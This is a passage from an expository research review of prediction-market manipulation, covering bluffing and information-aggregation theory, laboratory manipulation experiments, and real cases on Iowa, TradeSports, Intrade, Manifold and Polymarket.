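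The condition can fail if Alice has much more to gain from convincing Bob that her news is good when it is actually bad. In a second example, the event is certain only if both traders have good news, which is rare because their signals nearly always disagree (98 percent of the time in the version described here). If Alice has bad news, she expects Bob to have good news. If she then convinces him that hers is good too, he takes the event as certain and raises the price from 0.02 to 1, which is worth about 96 to her. If she has good news, she expects Bob to have bad news, and convincing him is worth only about 4. She would therefore be willing to raise the price to 0.66 with bad news but only to 0.12 with good news. Because she would be willing to set any price with bad news that she would set with good news, some of her information never reaches the market.

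Information can also get lost when the condition holds. The flu example has another equilibrium, in which Alice moves the price to 0.64 whatever her news is, so Bob learns nothing from it. He treats any other price as a sign of bad news, so she has no reason to choose a different one. Her news is good 90 percent of the time, so the market loses little accuracy when Bob doesn't learn it, but the same thing can happen when the lost information matters more.

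Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that traders are more likely to reach the informative equilibria. They eliminate some of the others by assuming that when Bob sees a price, he rules out the possibility that Alice had information with which she could only lose by choosing it. They also show that the informative equilibria give the two traders the highest combined payoff if Alice's outside payoff rises at a constant or increasing rate with the price. But in the flu example, the uninformative equilibrium survives the assumption about Bob, and Alice prefers it. She loses 2.5 on average by proving her good news, against 0.2 by always moving the price to 0.64. The theory therefore shows that the price can reflect her information, but doesn't guarantee it.

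The results are worse if Bob isn't sure that Alice has a stake, which is the more realistic case on an exchange with anonymous accounts. An honest Alice, who has no stake, trades to 0.64 when she has good news. If she has a stake and bad news, she can pass for the honest trader by also trading to 0.64, at a cost of 2.1. The honest Alice could distinguish herself by trading past 0.64, but she has no reason to pay for that because she doesn't care what Bob does next. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove that if 0.64 is below Y_T, Bob can't tell the two apart in any equilibrium, even if he knows exactly how likely she is to have a stake. He still discounts her trade by the right amount on average, but good news from honest traders has less effect.

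### What trading reveals in the end

Traders who bluff or withhold information delay its effect on the price. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) shows that the contract determines whether traders who only want to profit in the market can keep information out of the price for good.

Let Ω be a finite set of possible states of the world. X(ω) is the contract's value in state ω, and Πᵢ(ω) is what trader i knows in that state, meaning the set of states that this trader can't rule out. The traders share a prior P, a starting probability for each state. A contract is non-separable if there are some prior P and some number v for which

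E_P[X | Πᵢ(ω)] = v for every trader i and every state ω with P(ω) > 0

while P also gives a positive probability to some state where X(ω) differs from v. In words, all the traders could agree that v is the right price, whatever their own signals, even though v may be wrong. A contract for which this is impossible is separable.

A contract that pays 1 if two fair coins show the same face is non-separable. Alice sees one coin and Bob sees the other. Whatever face each of them sees, the chance of a match is still 0.50, so neither has a reason to trade at a price of 0.50, even though their observations together determine the payout.

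The contract that pays 1 if both coins are heads is separable. A trader whose coin is tails knows the contract is worth 0, so the traders can all agree on a price only if that price is right. Contracts on whether a total passes a threshold are also separable. One example is a contract on whether a candidate wins a majority when each trader knows some of the votes.

Let yₖ be the price after the k-th round of trading. Ostrovsky's theorem states that if the contract is separable, then in every equilibrium and for every ε > 0,

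Pr(|yₖ − X(ω)| > ε) → 0 as k → ∞

If the contract is non-separable, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium for which the price fails to converge to X(ω), the contract's value given the traders' pooled information. When that information doesn't settle the outcome, X(ω) is the contract's expected value. Ostrovsky proves this failure of convergence both for scoring-rule market makers such as the LMSR and for a version of Kyle's market with several informed traders.

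The proof for scoring rules uses an imaginary outsider who has no private information but sees every price and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs can't keep changing by large amounts forever, so they eventually settle. Suppose they settle while the contract's value is still uncertain. If the contract is separable, at least one trader then has a signal that puts their estimate some distance from the price, and this remains true round after round. That trader could make a profit that doesn't shrink toward zero but never takes it, which contradicts the assumption that every trader maximizes profit.

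The theorem concerns only the final price after unlimited trading, so someone who reads the price earlier may be misled by a bluff. It also assumes that traders have no outside incentives. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail to pool all the traders' information if some traders are ambiguity averse, meaning that they dislike bets with unknown odds. The opening price can then influence how much information the market pools, which gives whoever sets it some power over the result. The paper defines a narrower class of "strongly separable" contracts that avoids the problem.

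Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a small change in what traders privately know can make a separable contract non-separable, and they study markets where traders can acquire more signals as a remedy. A non-separable contract can also still reveal what a trader knows. The matching-coins contract fails because the coins are exactly fair. If each landed heads 60 percent of the time, Alice's estimate would be 0.60 after heads and 0.40 after tails, so an honest trade would reveal her coin. Ostrovsky leaves open whether the price always comes to reflect strategic traders' information in such cases.

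### A shared prior can be wrong

The most important limit for a market of copies of one model is the shared prior. Ostrovsky assumes that the traders start from the same prior and that it is correct, meaning that the true state is drawn with those probabilities. Trading then brings the price to what the pooled private information implies under that prior, but it does not test whether the prior is correct.

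Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a probability of 0.20, although the public evidence supports 0.50. Their private signals together favor the event by 3 to 1, which moves them from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, and the price settles at 0.43. Had they started from 0.50, they would have reached the correct odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75. The price reflects all their private information, and neither expects to profit by moving it. A trader with a better starting estimate would expect a large profit, but the theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes all traders share a prior.

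Copies of one model come closer to having a common prior than people do, which makes the theorem's assumption easier to satisfy. This is one reason Galanis could use separable contracts to test whether language-model traders pool their signals. A successful test shows that the traders can combine what each was told, but it doesn't measure how good their common prior is.

### Traders who know the same thing

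Bluffing relies on having information that others lack. If the price is 0.50 and Alice and Bob both know that the right probability is 0.60, whoever trades first expects to earn 2.0 by moving the price to 0.60 (with b at 100). If Alice instead pushes the price down to 0.40 to buy at a lower price later, she expects to lose 6.1, and Bob expects to earn 8.1 by trading before she returns. Chen and colleagues note that under a scoring rule, traders with identical information race to use it first.

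Kyle's market shows how strong this competition is. With one round of trading and N informed traders who all know v, each one buys

x = (v − p₀) / ((N + 1) · λ)

Together they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way to v on average. A single trader moves it halfway, as before, and ten move it ten elevenths of the way. The typical error falls to √(Σ/(N + 1)), and their combined expected profit falls to σ_u · √Σ · √N/(N + 1). With the earlier values of √Σ = 0.10 and σ_u = 100, this gives:

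| Informed traders | Typical error | Combined profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

Repeated trading sharpens the contrast between one informed trader and several. Kyle's lone informed trader spreads purchases over many rounds to avoid revealing the information too soon. In *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) model the same kind of market with several traders who have the same information. Anyone who waits leaves the profit to the others, so they trade aggressively and reveal most of what they know very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks to zero, they reveal all of it immediately.

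This result assumes that the traders don't cooperate. Ostrovsky leaves open whether two fully informed traders could tacitly agree to keep a price wrong while both profit from it.

Information reaches the price more slowly when traders' signals partly differ. Foster and Viswanathan (1996) and Back, Cao and Willard (2000) extended Kyle's model to several traders who each know something the others don't. Competition removes the profit from the information they share, but each trader has a reason to trade gradually on what only they know. According to Ostrovsky, the price in these models still ends up at or near the value that the pooled information implies.

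By contrast, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994) find in *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information* that risk-averse traders use their information quickly even when they have no competitors.

Fast revelation leaves little reward for research. If ten traders each pay 3 for the same private poll, they share a trading profit of only 2.9. Fast revelation also brings a shared mistake into the price sooner. If 100 traders estimate v at 0.60 when it is 0.50, and the market makers trust them as before, the same competition pushes the price to about 0.599, and each trader who hurried to buy loses money on average.

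## What happened when laboratory markets were manipulated?

Laboratory experimenters give traders their information, so they can calculate the price that the pooled information implies and measure how far manipulators move the market price from it. This is hard to do in a real market, where nobody knows exactly what each trader knew. The experimenters also choose which traders to pay for distorting the market price. The results of four such experiments range from no measurable harm to a complete loss of information.

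### A bias in a known direction

Hanson, Oprea and David Porter ran the earliest of the four, reported in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They borrowed a design from the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder in which an asset pays one of three amounts. Half of the traders learn one amount that it will not pay, and the other half learn the other wrong amount. Suppose the amounts are 0, 40 and 100, and the asset will pay 40. Traders who have ruled out 0 expect it to pay 70 on average, and those who have ruled out 100 expect 20. Together the two groups have enough information to identify 40 as the right amount, but trading has to combine it.

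Some traders then received a bonus that rose with the median price of all trades, so they wanted a high price whatever the asset was worth. They did not make the price less accurate, because the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept an offer. For instance, a trader who expects asking prices to be too high can reject one they would otherwise have accepted. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) points out that the other traders knew the direction of the bias. This is the easy case in Hanson and Oprea's theorem, where traders discount the manipulation they expect.

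Each manipulator also had a reason to leave the costly trades to the others, because a higher median price paid all of them, including any who had done nothing to raise it. And the markets may have been less accurate to begin with than they seem. Deck and colleagues write that prices in markets of this design reach the right amount when nobody manipulates them, but *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes the 2006 markets as pooling information incompletely even without manipulation.

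### Observers who can watch the bidding

Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, paid manipulators for changing what other people believed. Tila and Porter (2008), in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, describe the design in detail. Eight traders each started with 200 in cash and two tickets, which were worth either 0 or 100. Each trader also got a private clue that was right two times in three. A clue in favor of 100 doubles the odds and a clue against it halves them, so if n of the eight clues are favorable, the odds are

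2^(2n − 8) to 1

With six favorable clues, the odds are 16 to 1, so a price that reflected all of them would be 94. Five observers without clues watched every bid, offer and trade, then guessed 0 or 100, earning 250 for a correct guess.

In half of the sessions, four of the eight traders also had a target, T, and received a bonus of

200 − 2 · |T − F|

where F is the average of the five guesses. The four shared the same target, which was 100 in half of the rounds and matched the truth half of the time. There were three sessions of 16 rounds with manipulators and three without.

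The manipulators did try to move the price, as bids were higher when the target was 100 and asking prices were lower when it was 0. The average price rose by 7 points with a target of 100 and didn't change with a target of 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' guesses became less accurate.

The size of the bonus may explain some of this. Winning over one observer moves F by 20, which is worth 40 to a manipulator, but overpaying by 20 for each of two tickets also costs 40.

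Tila and Porter later showed the trade prices from these sessions to new forecasters, who did not see the sequence of bids and offers behind them. Their estimates imply the following chances that a forecaster picks the answer the clues favor when six of the eight clues agree:

| What the forecaster saw | No manipulators | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| All bids, offers and trades as they happened | 74% | 68% |
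| Trade prices only | 69% | 53% |

When manipulators were present, forecasters who saw only prices did not do statistically significantly better than chance. This is a serious limitation, because many people who use a prediction market look only at its price.

In the top row, the drop from 74% to 68% is statistically significant in Tila and Porter's pooled analysis (p = 0.006), although Oprea and colleagues had found no evidence of harm in the same sessions. Each condition had only three groups of traders, which is too few to tell whether the loss was small or zero.

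### One manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. Eight traders each received 300 in cash and the same kind of clue as before. The manipulator knew the true outcome and had 1,200, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how badly a group of forecasters did, not on trading profits or losses.

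Each forecaster divided a total of 100 between the two outcomes. Under the payment rule, a risk-neutral forecaster did best by choosing a split close to their honest probability. The manipulator earned $12.50 in a round if the forecasters put everything on the wrong outcome and $6.25 if they put half on it.

Four people took turns as the manipulator in 16 of the 20 rounds. All four had been among the better earners in an earlier session, whereas the ordinary traders were new to the game. These traders knew that a manipulator might be active but not when.

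The correlation between the average price and the price implied by all the clues was 0.69 in a comparison session without manipulators, and 0.59 in another whose traders had as much cash in total as those in the manipulated market. With manipulators, it was 0.02. Thirty forecasters watched the manipulated market, and their forecasts were no better. Ten of them had never taken part in such an experiment, and their forecasts had a correlation of −0.51 with the true outcome, which is worse than random guessing.

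The manipulators mostly kept the price near the middle instead of driving it to the wrong end. The average price was 8 points from 50 when they were active and 16 points from 50 when they were not. The number of trades per round rose from 16 to 26 when they were active.

The manipulators also made money in almost 70% of their rounds, though they had no reason to try. The ordinary traders lost 9% of their cash on average, or about 216 in total, which gave the manipulator a return of about 18%. In the theory, informed traders correct a false price because they profit from the manipulator's losses. Here the manipulator was the best informed person in the market and profited from the other traders' losses.

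Veiga and Vorsatz tested a robot that always bought early and sold late without knowing the outcome. It also made a profit, but it distorted prices much less. According to Deck and colleagues, the robot raised the average price only when the asset's value was low and some traders knew the value for certain, and it had no significant effect on the last price.

The main weakness of Deck and colleagues' experiment is that they ran only one session per condition, so only one group of eight traders faced the manipulators. That group may have been poor at pooling information even without manipulation. In its four rounds without an active manipulator, the average price stayed between 56 and 63, although the clues implied about 6 in one round and at least 80 in the other three. Four rounds are too few to show whether the traders were unskilled or mistakenly suspected manipulation.

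### Completed trades and standing offers

Although the manipulators took part in 57% of the trades, they placed only 22% of the bids and asks. They often accepted other people's offers, so the offers still waiting in the order book came mostly from ordinary traders. Deck and colleagues measured "excess bids", the number of waiting bids minus the number of waiting asks:

| | Share worth 0 | Share worth 100 |
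|---|---|---|
| Excess bids, no manipulator | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| Excess bids, manipulator | −4.0 | −1.9 |
| Average price, no manipulator | 61 | 71 |
| Average price, manipulator | 55 | 59 |

With a manipulator present, excess bids still differed significantly between the two outcomes (p = 0.043), but the average price did not (p = 0.208). The five forecasters who earned the most responded to excess bids and mostly ignored prices, while the five who earned the least followed prices.

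This would be hard to turn into a rule for reading markets, because a forecaster would first have to know whether a manipulator was active. A reading of −1.9 meant that the share was probably worth 100 if one was active and probably worth 0 if not. Deck and colleagues suggest unusually heavy trading as a warning sign, but news can also increase trading.

Manipulators can also change tactics. In Oprea and colleagues' sessions, manipulators distorted bids and asks more than trade prices. Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit forecasters who trust the order book. That seems likely, since an offer that nobody accepts costs the manipulator nothing.

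### Suspicion without a manipulator

*Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, by Lawrence Choo, Todd Kaplan and Ro'i Zultan, uses a market meant to work very well when nobody manipulates it. The market had three securities, one for each possible state of the world, and each paid 10 if its state was the true one. As in the 2006 experiment, half of the eight traders could rule out one wrong state, and the other half could rule out the other wrong state.

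Four managers saw the trade prices and then voted on a policy. The policy that suited the true state paid each manager 400, and either of the other two cost them 400. They could also keep the status quo, which paid 100. Voting for a policy is therefore worthwhile only if its chance p of being right satisfies

400p − 400(1 − p) > 100

or p > 0.625. Without help from the market, each policy has a chance of one third, so a manager should choose the status quo.

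Each session had 14 rounds, and in some rounds two of the traders became manipulators. They received 1,000 if the managers adopted the policy for the state that they knew to be false, and lost 400 if the managers adopted either of the other policies. In seven sessions, the experimenters announced whether each round had manipulators. In another seven, the managers and the other traders knew only that each round had a 50% chance of having them.

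The last two columns of the table show the average payoff for a manager whose vote decides the outcome. The second-to-last column gives the payoff if managers vote for the policy with the highest-priced security, and the last column gives the payoff from the votes they actually cast.

| | Highest price on the true state | Right policy adopted | Payoff from following prices | Payoff from actual votes |
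|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, announced | 93% | 93% | 343 | 312 |
| No manipulators, not announced | 95% | 76% | 374 | 237 |
| Manipulators, announced | 75% | 59% | 200 | 78 |
| Manipulators, not announced | 68% | 43% | 143 | 78 |

The second row shows the effect of suspicion alone. Prices indicated the right policy 95% of the time, yet the managers gave up more than a third of what they could have earned by following them. The share of votes for the status quo rose from 2% to 13% (p = 0.045). The share for the right policy fell from 88% to 71%, though the statistical evidence for this fall is weaker (p = 0.065).

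When there were manipulators, prices became less reliable, but following them would still have paid more than the status quo on average. The managers earned less than the 100 they could have had by choosing the status quo, because many voted for a policy that the prices didn't favor. They cast 30% of their votes this way when the experimenters had announced manipulators, compared with 8% when they had announced that there were none. Caution can't explain the low earnings, because a cautious manager would have chosen the status quo. Even in manipulated rounds, when the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was on the true state in 25 of 28 markets.

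But some distrust was justified. In five of the fourteen sessions, a manager who followed prices in the manipulated rounds would have earned less than the status quo paid. Managers were also most willing to follow prices in the four sessions where the prices were always right, which suggests they could partly tell a good market from a bad one.

Distrust of markets may also lead people to choose a method that performs worse. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had an incentive to manipulate. Markets outperformed group discussions, but both participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more.

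### Why the results differ

The manipulators who held the largest share of the money did the least harm, so larger budgets do not explain the harm. The table leaves out the 2006 experiment, where the manipulators did not reduce accuracy and also bore their own trading losses.

| Experiment | Manipulators' share of traders' wealth | Most that one manipulator could gain outside the market | One manipulator's trading wealth | Harm |
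|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oprea and colleagues | One half | 200 | 300 | Little or none for observers who saw all offers |
| Choo and colleagues | One quarter | 1,400 | 250 | Highest price wrong in 25–32% of markets, up from 5–7% |
| Deck and colleagues | One third | Up to $12.50 a round | Did not count toward pay | No detectable information left in prices |

The amount of harm follows manipulators' outside incentives much more closely. In Oprea and colleagues' sessions, a manipulator who spent freely could lose more in the market than the bonus was worth. In Choo and colleagues' sessions, the difference between the best and worst policies was more than five times a manipulator's trading wealth, so trading losses hardly mattered, and in Deck and colleagues' session they didn't matter at all.

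How a budget is divided may still matter. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, a single manipulator had four times the cash of any other trader. Oprea and colleagues' sessions had four manipulators, each of whom could hope that the others would pay to distort the price.

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner et al., 2017) offers further evidence that the risk of loss restrains manipulators. In the markets it studied, where prices directly determined a decision, manipulation disappeared once the presence of another trader made it risky.

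The other traders' knowledge also matters, but knowing that manipulators are present helps much less than knowing what they want. In the 2006 experiment, every manipulator wanted to push the price up, so traders could allow for it. Choo and colleagues told traders that manipulators were active but not which security they would try to inflate. This raised the share of markets in which the true state had the highest price only from 68% to 75%. Traders in Deck and colleagues' experiment knew neither when a manipulator was active nor which outcome the manipulator wanted to hide.

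These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the four experiments differ in many ways and none varied the manipulators' budget or pay while keeping everything else the same. A search for laboratory work from 2025 and 2026 found studies of how markets pool information, and some with language-model traders, but none that paid human manipulators to distort a prediction market.

The experiments also leave out the responses to manipulation that Hanson's defense of prediction markets depends on. Traders were given their clues and could not buy better ones, and nobody with more money could join when the price looked wrong. The results therefore show how well a fixed group of traders can use the information and cash they already have to resist a manipulator. A real market with open entry could do better if outsiders notice the false price and know enough to bet against it.

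## What happened when real markets were manipulated?

Outsiders can join a real market and bet against a false price, which the laboratory experiments didn't allow. But researchers don't know what the price would have been without the manipulation. To get around this, some have placed bets themselves, each on a randomly chosen side. Others have examined suspicious trades after the fact. In some markets the distortion disappeared within minutes or hours, while in others more than half of it remained two months later.

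### Planted bets at racetracks and in Iowa

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of $500 or $1,000 on horses and then cancelled them. A racetrack pools the money and divides it among the winners, so a large bet visibly shortens a horse's odds. Camerer compared each horse with another that had similar odds beforehand. The bets tended slightly to attract other people's money, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Some bettors seem to have taken a large bet as a sign of inside knowledge, and others did not. Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, and according to Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), who report a much larger experiment in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

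Cancelling the bets made the experiment free, but it also made the odds easier to restore, because nobody had to bet against money that had been withdrawn. Camerer therefore tested whether a large bet misleads other bettors, but not whether they can afford to correct the odds when the bet stays in place.

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made eleven planned sets of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential campaign, roughly ten days apart, and left their money in. They used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. They traded in the evening, when few people were watching and a sudden price move might look like a response to news. The trades came to $3,116, about 2 percent of all the trading in those markets. On average, the price of the contract they bought rose by 4 percent in the first half hour.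 Half of the rise disappeared within two hours and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa market offered two kinds of contract on the same election. One paid if a party won the most votes, and the other paid according to the party's share of the vote. In seven of the eleven cases, Rhode and Strumpf traded only one kind. Real news should have moved the prices of both, but the kind they didn't trade hardly moved, so other traders apparently did not mistake their trades for news. However, there were only eleven cases, and the attempts to move prices were modest.

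### Suspected attacks on election markets

Rhode and Strumpf also studied trades that other people had made. On October 15, 2004, the contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes on the exchange TradeSports, which quoted prices from 0 to 100. The exchange confirmed that one investor's trades had caused the fall. Five minutes after the fall began, the price was no longer statistically distinguishable from its earlier level. A month earlier, a 13-point drop had taken about 45 minutes to fade.

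The October seller put about $20,000 into the attack, and would have lost a little over a tenth of that by buying the contracts back straight away. The attack failed as a way of changing the forecast, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported the drop, and a full-page advertisement in the paper would have cost $200,000. Rhode and Strumpf point out that someone who wanted publicity may have got it cheaply.

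Rhode and Strumpf's oldest evidence comes from New York, where people bet openly on elections between 1880 and 1944. In 1916 bettors staked the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party workers also bet, and the Democratic organization Tammany Hall was said to keep a fund for betting. In newspapers of the period, they found 46 accusations of foul play. Nineteen alleged a real attempt to move the odds, and the rest concerned sham bets between friends or offers that the bettor withdrew as soon as somebody accepted.

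In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 0.12 over two days around an alleged Democratic attack, then fell back sharply. Alleged Republican attacks lowered it by only 0.02, and it recovered the next day. When Rhode and Strumpf included races for governor and mayor, the price was still above its earlier range five days after an alleged Democratic attack, so local markets may have been easier to manipulate. However, these attacks are unproven, and some of the price moves may have been responses to real news.

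### One trader against Intrade

Eight years after the TradeSports attacks, a single account did much better at holding a price. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) examined every trade in Intrade's 2012 presidential market, where people wagered more than $230 million. The account, which they call Trader B, supplied a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the market's last two weeks and lost almost $6.9 million.

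Trader B used large standing offers instead of sudden purchases. On the afternoon of election day, Intrade's order book held bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices of 28 to 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Each contract paid $10 if its candidate won. Buying all the Obama contracts on offer at 7:30 in the evening would have taken more than $100,000, and traders couldn't transfer money to Intrade at short notice. Meanwhile, Obama's price was rising on Betfair, a larger British exchange. Trader B spent over $375,000 in the next 90 minutes to hold Intrade's price steady. At 9 o'clock Trader B paused, and Intrade's Obama price jumped to Betfair's level.

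Prices on the two exchanges had differed for months, usually by 5 to 10 points. Rothschild records elsewhere that at one moment in October, the same Romney contract was on sale for 19.6 cents on Betfair while buyers on Intrade were offering 29.8 cents. In principle, anyone could have made a sure profit by buying on Betfair and selling on Intrade, but this meant tying up money on both exchanges, exchanging dollars for pounds and paying Betfair's fee on winnings.

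The $6.9 million loss overstates the cost of distorting the price, because Trader B would have lost most of that money on the same bet at undistorted prices. Trader B traded about 2.06 million contracts, which would have paid $20.6 million if Romney had won. If Betfair's prices were right and Trader B overpaid by 5 to 10 points, the expected loss from overpaying was roughly $1 million to $2 million. That is small next to the $2.6 billion the campaigns and their allies spent on the election.

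Rothschild and Sethi can't prove that Trader B was a manipulator, but they think political manipulation was the most likely motive. Someone who simply thought Romney was underpriced could have bought more cheaply on Betfair, though Americans found it hard to use. Someone hedging against a Romney victory would have needed investments that his victory would hurt, but the broad stock index barely reacted when his chances improved. Outsiders could see the price gap with Betfair and discussed it at the time, so the trader probably didn't fool many people.

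### Random shocks to 817 markets

These cases involve a handful of markets, mostly on elections. Rasooly and Rozzi instead placed bets in hundreds of markets on Manifold, a website whose users create and settle markets on almost any subject. Most of its markets use a play currency, mana, but its prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 40 percent happen about 40 percent of the time. During the experiment, which began in December 2023, users could donate winnings to charity at 100 mana to the dollar.

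Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets with fewer than ten traders, markets less than a week old, markets too closely related to others in the sample, and markets where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 mana ($2). They randomly assigned each of the 817 remaining markets to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price had risen by 5 points, in another they bought "no" shares until it had fallen by 5 points, and in the third they did nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

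Because the bets pushed markets up or down at random, news about the events can't explain a lasting price difference between the groups. The main measure is the difference between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups, adjusted for each market's price just before the bet.

| Time since the bets | Gap in points | Share of the original gap that had gone |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10.0 | 0% |
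| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

A few traders reacted within the first hour, so the first hourly prices already showed slightly less than the full push. Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week. The 60-day estimate is less precise than the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points, but it is clearly above zero.

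By then 46 of the markets had settled, so the bets could no longer affect their prices. In the remaining markets, the gap between the "yes" and "no" groups was 5.9 points. Compared with the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi had left alone, prices were about 3.3 points higher in the "yes" group and 2.6 points lower in the "no" group.

On Manifold, a single bet of at most $2 moved the price by 5 points, and on average more than half of that distortion remained two months later. This counts against the argument that a manipulator must keep spending money to hold a price at a false level. Rasooly and Rozzi placed only one bet in each market. They suspect that a real manipulator, who could bet repeatedly and vary the size of the bets, would do better.

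### Why the price came only part of the way back

Their explanation starts from the way Manifold sets prices. An automatic market maker holds a reserve of y "yes" shares and n "no" shares. In a market that opened at 0.50, it keeps the product y · n constant, and the price of a small purchase of "yes" is

p = n / (n + y)

Suppose both reserves are 1,000, so p is 0.50. To raise the price to 0.55, a manipulator must pay about 105.5 and receives 201 "yes" shares, which leaves reserves of about 904.5 "yes" and 1,105.5 "no".

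The model's basic version has eleven other traders, each with wealth of 100. Their estimates of the event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and they are cautious, so nobody bets everything. After the push, the program picks traders at random, one at a time, and lets each adjust their bets. On average over 10,000 simulated runs, the price goes back only about 40 percent of the way from 0.55 to 0.50.

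The price stops there because the traders are cautious and want to be paid for taking on more risk, like the market makers in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's version of Kyle's market. Before the push, every trader held as many shares as they wanted at a price of 0.50. To bring the price all the way back, they would together have to buy another 201 "no" shares for 95.5, or about 9 percent of everything they own. With more traders, each takes on less of the risk, and the price returns further and faster.

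Deference to price, the weight a trader gives to the current price when forming a belief, also slows the correction. Rasooly and Rozzi write this weight as λ. A trader whose own estimate is π and who sees a price of p then believes

λp + (1 − λ)π

Suppose a trader with an estimate of 0.50 sees the price at 0.55. If λ is 0, the contract looks overpriced by 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the trader's belief moves to 0.525, and the contract looks overpriced by 0.025. If λ is 1 for everyone, nobody sees a mistake and the price doesn't go back. Agreement among the traders had the opposite effect in the simulations, where a push was hardest to sustain when everyone had started from the same estimate and did not revise it.

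The model measures time in trades, not days, so it leaves out the simpler possibility that a distortion lasts because nobody is looking at the market. This was probably important on Manifold. In their plan for a later experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi counted only 104 markets in the two shocked groups, about one in five, that had any trades in the 24 hours before the bet.

### Which markets resisted

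The sample was large enough to compare different kinds of market. This table shows how much of the push had disappeared after a week.

| Feature of the market | Markets with it | Markets without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
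| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |

All five differences go in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi expected, though only the first is significant at the 5 percent level. The Metaculus comparison is the most informative about deference. Metaculus publishes its own probability for each question, so a trader who can look there has less need to treat Manifold's price as evidence. But only about 9 percent of the markets had a matching question on Metaculus, and those questions may also have attracted better informed traders. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign any of these features at random, and popular questions tend to have several of them. The table can therefore help someone guess which markets are fragile, but it doesn't show that adding traders or publishing an outside forecast would make them less fragile.

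Manipulation affected prices in all of these groups. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63 percent of the price change it caused remained after a week.

One objection is that people don't take play money seriously. In September 2024, Manifold announced markets in a second currency, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, less a 5 percent fee on withdrawals. Rasooly and Rozzi registered a plan for a second experiment and placed bets in 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025. This time they moved prices by 4 points, partly because their first paper was already circulating and a run of 5-point jumps might have looked suspicious. There were too few markets to have a third group in which they placed no bets. The bets cost $15.72 per market on average and $1,729.20 in total.

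Prices were higher in the "yes" group than in the "no" group on all six days with complete data, and the 8-point gap shrank over time. Manifold cut the seventh day short when it announced that it was closing its cash markets and suspended most trading in them. Rasooly and Rozzi estimate a correction of 43 percent for markets with recent trading, compared with 51 percent for similar markets in the first experiment, but the sample is too small to tell whether the difference is real. The results give no sign that real money made prices much harder to manipulate, at least in markets of this size.

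### The French trader on Polymarket

Researchers who plant a bet know that it isn't based on information, but everyone else has to guess. In October 2024, Polymarket said that one French trader controlled four accounts that had spent more than $45 million betting that Donald Trump would be elected, according to Bloomberg's *Election-Betting Site Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024). The bets appeared to be raising Trump's price, and some people feared that they were meant to influence voters. The trader, who called himself Théo, said that he only wanted to make money and had "absolutely no political agenda" (Fortune, 2024). Polymarket found no evidence of manipulation.

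Trump won, and the analytics firm Chainalysis put Théo's profit at $78.7 million, according to The Block. A single election is very weak evidence about whether either Théo or the losing Trader B was well informed. Suppose someone thought before the vote that Théo was equally likely to be an informed trader, in which case Trump's chance was 0.75, or a trader with no special information, in which case it was 0.50. Trump's victory raises the probability that Théo was informed from 50 to only 60 percent. Théo also bet on Trump to win the popular vote, which many people considered unlikely, and on several states. Those bets add some evidence, but much less than separate events would, because results within one election tend to be correlated.

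One-sided buying doesn't identify a manipulator either. Rothschild and Sethi found that 87 percent of the traders in Intrade's 2012 market never changed the side they bet on.

The way a trader buys is more revealing. An informed trader has a reason to hide the size of the order and use the cheapest exchange. A manipulator wants the price to move and may not mind if other traders notice. Trader B paid more than Betfair's price and defended particular price levels with huge visible offers, which looks like manipulation. Théo's use of four accounts is harder to interpret. Splitting up a large purchase hides it from the market, as an informed trader would want, but it can also make one person's opinion look like that of several people. Polymarket knew who he was and outsiders did not, but it had a commercial interest in finding that its prices were sound.

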